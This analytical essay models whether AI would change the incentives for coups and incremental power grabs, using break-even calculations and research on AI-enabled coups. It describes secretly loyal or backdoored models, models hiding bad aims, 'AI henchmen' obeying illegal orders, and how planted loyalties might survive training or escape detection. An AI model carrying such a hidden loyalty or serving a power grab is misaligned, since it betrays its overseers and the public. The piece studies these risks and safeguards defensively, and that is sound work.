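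None of this shows that a model in use today has a secret loyalty. The closest public example is from July 2025, when users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Musk owns xAI, the company that made Grok, and xAI said the behaviour was unintended. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models couldn't yet scheme for a hidden master across many situations but might soon be able to. Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November that models were getting better at hiding bad aims. That would remove one obstacle, but hiding an aim is easier than carrying out a coup.

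Forethought's examples of AI-enabled coups are hypothetical, and the research on secret loyalties relies on laboratory experiments and the Grok incident, not on a documented plot. Plotters may already have used AI for small tasks, such as drafting a statement or translating a message, but the main coup datasets don't record AI use, and plotters have good reason to hide how they prepared.

Researchers have no set of AI-enabled coups to compare with ordinary ones, and no dataset supports a numerical estimate of how much AI changes a plotter's chance of success. They can measure how much work AI does, how many suppliers an army uses and how often auditors find a secret loyalty planted in an AI system. To estimate the change in odds from those measurements, they would need to know how often each obstacle has stopped a coup, and the records of failed plots are too incomplete to show that.

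## Whether better odds would outweigh the penalty

The break-even formula can show how much AI would have to improve a plotter's odds to outweigh the penalty for failure, and for whom the improvement would matter, even without an estimate of AI's actual effect. The examples below use made-up probabilities and payoffs, with the payoffs in arbitrary units.

If an officer's prize for a successful coup is 100, his penalty for a failed one is 100 and his baseline from staying loyal is 20, he needs a 60 percent chance of success for a coup to match loyalty. At 50 percent, a coup is worth 0 to him on average, so he does better by staying loyal. If AI raises his chance to 70 percent, the coup is worth 40 on average, twice his baseline, and he has a reason to attempt it.

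For this officer, better odds outweigh the penalty. They are worth so much to him partly because the penalty is large, since each extra percentage point turns a 1 percent chance of losing 100 into a 1 percent chance of winning 100. A harsher penalty makes better odds more valuable, but the plotter also needs a larger improvement for the coup to be worth attempting. With a penalty of 300, the same 20 points would add 80 to the value of the coup instead of 40, but would only raise it from −100 to −20.

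### The same improvement for different people

The four people in the table face the same prize and penalty, both 100. They differ only in what they can expect if they don't make a sudden attempt.

| Person | Value of the alternative | Break-even chance | Choice at 50% | Choice at 70% |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Officer who expects a purge | −50 | 25% | Acts | Acts |
| Officer with a secure career | 20 | 60% | Holds back | Acts |
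| President who can use small steps | 60 | 80% | Holds back | Holds back |
| Executive of a fast-growing AI company | 80 | 90% | Holds back | Holds back |

A 20-point improvement changes the decision of only one of the four. The officer who expects a purge would act with or without it. But rulers tend to purge rivals who are temporarily weak, so his chance of success may be closer to 15 percent. If AI doubled it to 30 percent, he would pass his break-even chance but still be more than twice as likely to fail as to succeed. AI could therefore lead to more failed coups as well as more successful ones.

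The executive's baseline of 80 is what he expects to gain if his company keeps growing. His present wealth and freedom count towards the penalty, because he would lose them if he failed. If those losses raised the penalty to 300, he would need a 95 percent chance of success. Daniel Filan raised a similar point when he interviewed Forethought's lead author for AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said the heads of AI companies seem to live comfortably, so even a small risk of disaster should worry them.

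An executive's baseline can also fall sharply. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive turns on the government when it tries to break up his company, which for him would be like a purge. If he expected the break-up to leave him 20 worse off than today, his break-even chance would fall from 90 to 40 percent, even though the coup had become no easier. Although fictional, the scenario suggests that a government should make sure it can withstand a reaction before threatening someone who controls very powerful AI.

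AI could also make the prize bigger. Forethought warns that people who seize power with AI might keep it indefinitely. If that doubled the prize to 200, the officer with a secure career would need only a 40 percent chance of success, so he would act at his current odds of 50 percent.

His followers might see things differently because, as Forethought also points out, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. The junior officer in an earlier example stood to gain 30 from a successful coup and needed a 77 percent chance of success. If he expected to keep only 5, he would need 95 percent. This seems to imply that a plotter who still needs some human help could find it harder to recruit, though Forethought doesn't draw that conclusion.

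### When small steps improve as well

The president in the table needs an 80 percent chance of success because a self-coup has to beat the 60 he could gain by small steps. Suppose that before AI, small steps were worth 20 to him and a self-coup, at 50 percent, was worth nothing. AI then raises his chance to 70 percent, which makes the self-coup worth 40, but it also raises the value of small steps to 60. He still prefers small steps by 20, the same margin as before.

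AI could make small steps much more rewarding without transforming politics. Suppose a campaign has five steps worth 20 each. It ends at the first blocked step, which incurs a loss of 2, but keeps its earlier gains. If each step has a 70 percent chance of passing, the campaign is worth about 37 on average. At 90 percent, it is worth about 73. A self-coup would need a 69 percent chance of success to match the first figure and an 86 percent chance to match the second.

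Better odds for a coup are therefore not enough to change the choice between a coup and small steps if AI helps both equally. A colonel has few lawful steps to take, so AI mainly affects his odds in a coup. A president can use AI for both, and may be able to use the same system. Davidson told AXRP that a president with an obedient robot army would probably avoid using more force than he needed, because he benefits if people still see his rule as legitimate. He could ignore one limit on his power after another as it became clear that nobody could stop him. In that case, the ability to carry out a coup would make small steps safer for him, and he might never need the coup.

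Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". As a rough justification, Davidson imagined two uncertain steps with a 40 percent chance each, which would give 16 percent. Both figures describe the chance that somebody tries and wins, so they can't be used in the break-even formula, which requires a plotter's chance of winning if he tries.

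### How AI could change the punishment for failure

A change in the penalty could matter as much as a change in the odds. If AI cut the average penalty from 100 to 50, the officer with a secure career would need a 47 percent chance of success instead of 60 percent, so he would act at his original 50 percent. If AI instead doubled the penalty from 100 to 200, he would need 73 percent, and an improvement to 70 percent would no longer be enough.

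A coup that uses fewer people leaves fewer to punish and fewer who can testify. Forethought notes that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might report the project. If the coup then failed, prosecutors would not have those workers as witnesses either.

But a plotter with few human followers may receive less mercy. In the African cases, fear of a popular insider's supporters may have helped some plotters escape execution. If a plotter's supporters were mostly AI systems, a ruler would risk less by killing him because there would be no faction to anger. This is an inference from older coups, and the writers on AI don't discuss it.

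AI could also stop the penalty from influencing anyone except the leader. A Lawfare article uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to the person they serve and willing to break the law for that person. An AI henchman would have neither the conscience nor the fear of prison that might lead a human subordinate to refuse an illegal order.

O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue in the Fordham Law Review that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and be loyal only within those limits. If they did, a plotter would again face refusals, even though his AI subordinates had no reason to fear a court.

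When AI causes harm, a court first has to establish which AI did it, according to the legal article *How to Count AIs*. This is hard because AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be several copies of different models. Investigators would then have to connect the system to a person.

Even that might not be enough for a conviction. A Just Security article explains that criminal law typically requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or willfully, and that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers. Someone who deliberately planted a loyalty in an AI system could claim it arose by accident, and a court might believe him because such systems do pick up behaviour that nobody intended.

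These problems would probably protect people who prepare a coup more than people who launch one. A coup is an open attempt to remove a leader, so prosecutors can easily identify a general who announces on television that he is in charge. The person an AI is secretly loyal to is also an obvious suspect, but an enemy could have planted the loyalty to incriminate him.

A plotter who uses AI could leave a record that two officers talking on a walk would not. He has to tell the AI what he wants, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that his instructions would have to be in fairly natural language and specific enough to direct the work. A saved conversation could therefore be better evidence than an accomplice's memory. Forethought wants AI companies to log and review this kind of use. It also suggests keeping digital fingerprints of finished models so that people can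 tell if someone has altered them.

Evidence of a plot may last longer than the plot itself. Davidson describes how someone might discover a secret loyalty by testing a stored model five years later with a method that didn't exist when the company trained it. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent a year, it would reach 41 percent over five years. A plotter would face that risk even if he had long since given up on a coup.

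Records are less of a threat to someone who controls them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the only agencies in a position to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that build them. A president might therefore be safe from the records until he left office. But they could also make leaving more dangerous, because a successor could read every unlawful order he had given to an AI system without persuading any official to testify.

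Forethought says that inserting a secret loyalty may not technically be illegal. Prosecutors might be able to use other laws, such as fraud or conspiracy laws, but they would have to show what the loyalty was for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says that a researcher caught planting one would lose their job, face prosecution or never work at a leading AI company again, but that agents of a foreign state would be harder to punish.

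Some rules may already apply before a company releases a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to include a company's internal use of AI. But breaking a deployment rule would usually bring a much lighter penalty than rebellion.

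AI seems more likely to lower the penalty for preparing a coup than the penalty for launching one and losing. None of these authors makes that comparison, and the answer could differ between countries. A government with good records and independent courts might find AI plots easier to prove than ordinary ones. A dictator who executes people on suspicion doesn't need proof, so if plots become harder to attribute, he might only punish more innocent people.

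### Gains that are harder to undo

AI may do more to protect an incremental power-seeker's gains than to change the penalty for a blocked step. A new government can repeal a law, but it may struggle to replace an AI system that runs a ministry if the officials who did the work have left.

Davidson argues that automating the government and the armed forces would also settle questions that people now leave open. If California declared independence illegally but with broad public support, soldiers and officials today would have to decide what to do. An automated army's design would already determine how it responded, even if no one had considered the case.

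Speed could also make mistakes harder to correct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and force people to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. Institutions that learn by slow trial and error might not keep up. The paper illustrates this with twentieth-century events happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts only 31 hours. A court that takes a year to hear a challenge to a president's new system could also be too slow.

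Suppose a president has completed five steps worth 20 each, but a later government has a 40 percent chance of reversing each one. The five steps are then worth 60 on average. If automation cuts the chance of reversal to 10 percent, they are worth 90, and a self-coup would need a 95 percent chance of success to match that, up from 80 percent.

The president's opponents can make the same calculation. Suppose a step would do them 20 units of harm if it lasted, while resisting it immediately would always work but do them 10 units of harm. If they have a 60 percent chance of reversing the step after the next election, waiting does them only 8 units of harm on average, so they wait. If that chance falls to 10 percent, the average rises to 18, so they resist at once. Opponents could therefore be more likely to block steps that are harder to undo.

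Opponents might also punish the attempt more severely. Someone who sees control of an automated army as permanent may respond to an attempt to gain it as he would to a coup. In the earlier example, where a blocked step had a one-in-ten chance of provoking an overthrow, the president needed a 37 percent chance of success. If the chance of an overthrow rose to one in two, he would need 72 percent. Small steps would then lose much of their advantage.

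This reaction is an inference that the writing on reversibility doesn't test. It also depends on opponents recognizing the step as a threat. Obedient AI might arrive through a contract meant to save money, or as an emergency measure when few people are checking. Forethought expects less scrutiny during a war, a pandemic or political instability. Opponents might learn how the system responds to illegal orders only after somebody gives it one.

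A law could keep some decisions reversible. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The Homeland Security Department could order a company to act, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. This power might help against a disloyal company, but it would offer less protection against a president, because the department and both officials answer to him. He could even use it to switch off AI that his opponents relied on.

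### If success were almost certain

Even a severe penalty does little to deter a plotter who is almost sure to win. With a 99 percent chance of a prize of 100 and a 1 percent chance of a penalty of 1,000, a coup would still be worth 89 on average.

Even if success were guaranteed, someone who expects 100 from doing nothing would have no reason to seize a prize of 100. Certain success would remove the fear of punishment, but people might still hold back because they are content with what they have or think seizing power is wrong.

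Some experts think AI could provide this kind of certainty. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain enough of an advantage to neutralize its opponents with little effort or risk. They mostly have rival states in mind, so applying the idea to a coup assumes that a small group could gain the same advantage over its own government.

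The other two doctrines reject different parts of this account. In the "extinction doctrine", people lose control of the most advanced AI, so the plotter would never receive the prize. In the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but doesn't allow one actor to prevail over all others. Many who hold this view expected slower progress, and the rapid rise in AI's share of AI research during 2026 is evidence against that expectation. But fast progress in research doesn't prove that anyone will gain a decisive military advantage.

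A plotter who believes he can't fail will ignore the penalty, so overestimating his chances is especially harmful to him. Suppose he puts his chance of success at 99 percent when it is really 80 percent. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 1,000, the coup's expected value is −120 instead of 89.

Davidson gives a reason why such mistakes are likely. A real army would use a variety of AI systems, perhaps hundreds of them controlling hundreds of types of equipment, rather than identical robots that all run one model. It could be very hard to know in advance whether a hidden loyalty would work across all those systems.

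The AI might also betray the plotter. Filan suggested that an executive who could plant a secret loyalty should wonder whether the AI already had one, and imagined a 1-in-20 chance. If the coup were otherwise certain to succeed, an executive with a baseline of 80 should attempt it only if the penalty he would suffer from a betrayal were less than 300.

Davidson was not convinced that this would stop anyone. A company that plans to sell its AI widely has already accepted some risk that the AI is disloyal, so a plot might add little to it. Filan replied that a plotter would also want to spread the AI faster and give it more power. Davidson agreed that this might make a company hesitate if it took the risk of disloyalty seriously. They therefore disagree largely about how much AI companies worry about that risk in their own products.

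Near-certain success is hard to reach if other people can resist with equally good AI. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. If that arrangement had a 30 percent chance of stopping a coup that would otherwise succeed 99 percent of the time, the plotter's chance of success would fall to about 69 percent, and the penalty for failure would matter again.

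But a plotter wouldn't have to control every system. Davidson thinks secret control of 10 percent of the forces could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers might see inaction as the safe choice when it is unclear who is in charge, but it could help a coup succeed.

Other countries could refuse to sell advanced AI to a government that seemed likely to misuse it, or sell only versions with safeguards. Davidson worries that this would only delay the problem, because China could eventually sell its own AI to autocracies. He also expects a new dictator in a leading AI power to be more aggressive abroad, which might give foreign governments stronger reasons to act against a coup there. If their response halved the prize from 100 to 50, a coup wouldn't tempt an executive with a baseline of 80, even if success were guaranteed.

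A dominant AI power might be able to ignore foreign pressure, but Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race would stay stable internally. So even a plotter who is certain of taking the capital can't be as certain of keeping it.

### Preparing quietly and waiting

So far the choice has been between a coup and small steps, but a person can combine them. In a mixed strategy, he prepares quietly, gives up if conditions stay poor and makes a sudden move only when his odds are high. (Game theorists use the same term for choosing at random, which is a different idea.)

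Suppose preparation lowers a plotter's payoff by 2 and has a 30 percent chance of creating an opportunity for a coup with a 90 percent chance of success. If the opportunity never comes, he returns to his baseline of 20. If success is worth 100 and failure is worth minus 100, this strategy is worth 36 on average. Doing nothing is worth 20, and an immediate coup with a 50 percent chance of success is worth zero. Preparation would be worthwhile even if the chance of an opportunity were only 4 percent.

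*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* similarly predicts that attackers will wait until AI can do AI research on its own and pass a secret loyalty to its successors, and that the secretly loyal AI will behave well for a long time before acting. Stix and colleagues also warn that a company could use its internal AI to gather power unnoticed, and that this could disrupt democracy gradually or abruptly.

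In Forethought's scenario about the break-up of a company, the chief executive first builds an ordinary industrial empire of factories and robots, and makes weapons only when the government moves against him. Until then, his preparation is also a profitable business, so he loses nothing if he never attempts a coup.

Davidson thinks company leaders will quite probably use AI to gradually increase their own influence, but may stop before a step as serious as planting a secret loyalty. Someone could therefore get close to having the means for a coup without deciding to attempt one. This fits Forethought's view that many potential plotters are opportunists, and it makes intentions a poor guide to the danger.

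Some preparation is hard to abandon. To survive later rounds of training, a secret loyalty would have to resist removal, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. If so, the person who planted it might also struggle to remove it, and old copies of the model could still incriminate him. A president who openly asks for obedient military AI can back out more easily because, as Davidson notes, he runs no risk of exposure. If he never gives an illegal order, he still has a more obedient army.

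Retreat also becomes dangerous once a sudden bid for power begins. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, called off his march towards Moscow in June 2023 and died in a plane crash two months later. AI might help someone choose a better moment to start, but there is little reason to think it would make stopping halfway safer.

Waiting also has risks, because a rival may catch up or the ruler may notice the preparation and carry out a purge. If the plotter in the example had a 10 percent chance of being caught while preparing, and would then lose 100, the value of his strategy would fall from 36 to 22. At 12 percent, he would do better to abandon it.

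By comparison, a harsher penalty for a failed coup does little to discourage preparation. Raising the penalty from 100 to 300 lowers the value of the strategy only from 36 to 30, because the plotter acts only when he is likely to win. A harsher penalty would still deter plotters from acting too early.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that deterrence needs both a credible chance of detection and a credible response. Against this strategy, detection and response both have to come during the preparation. That is hardest when a president prepares openly, because everyone can already see the system he is building and only his plans for it are secret.
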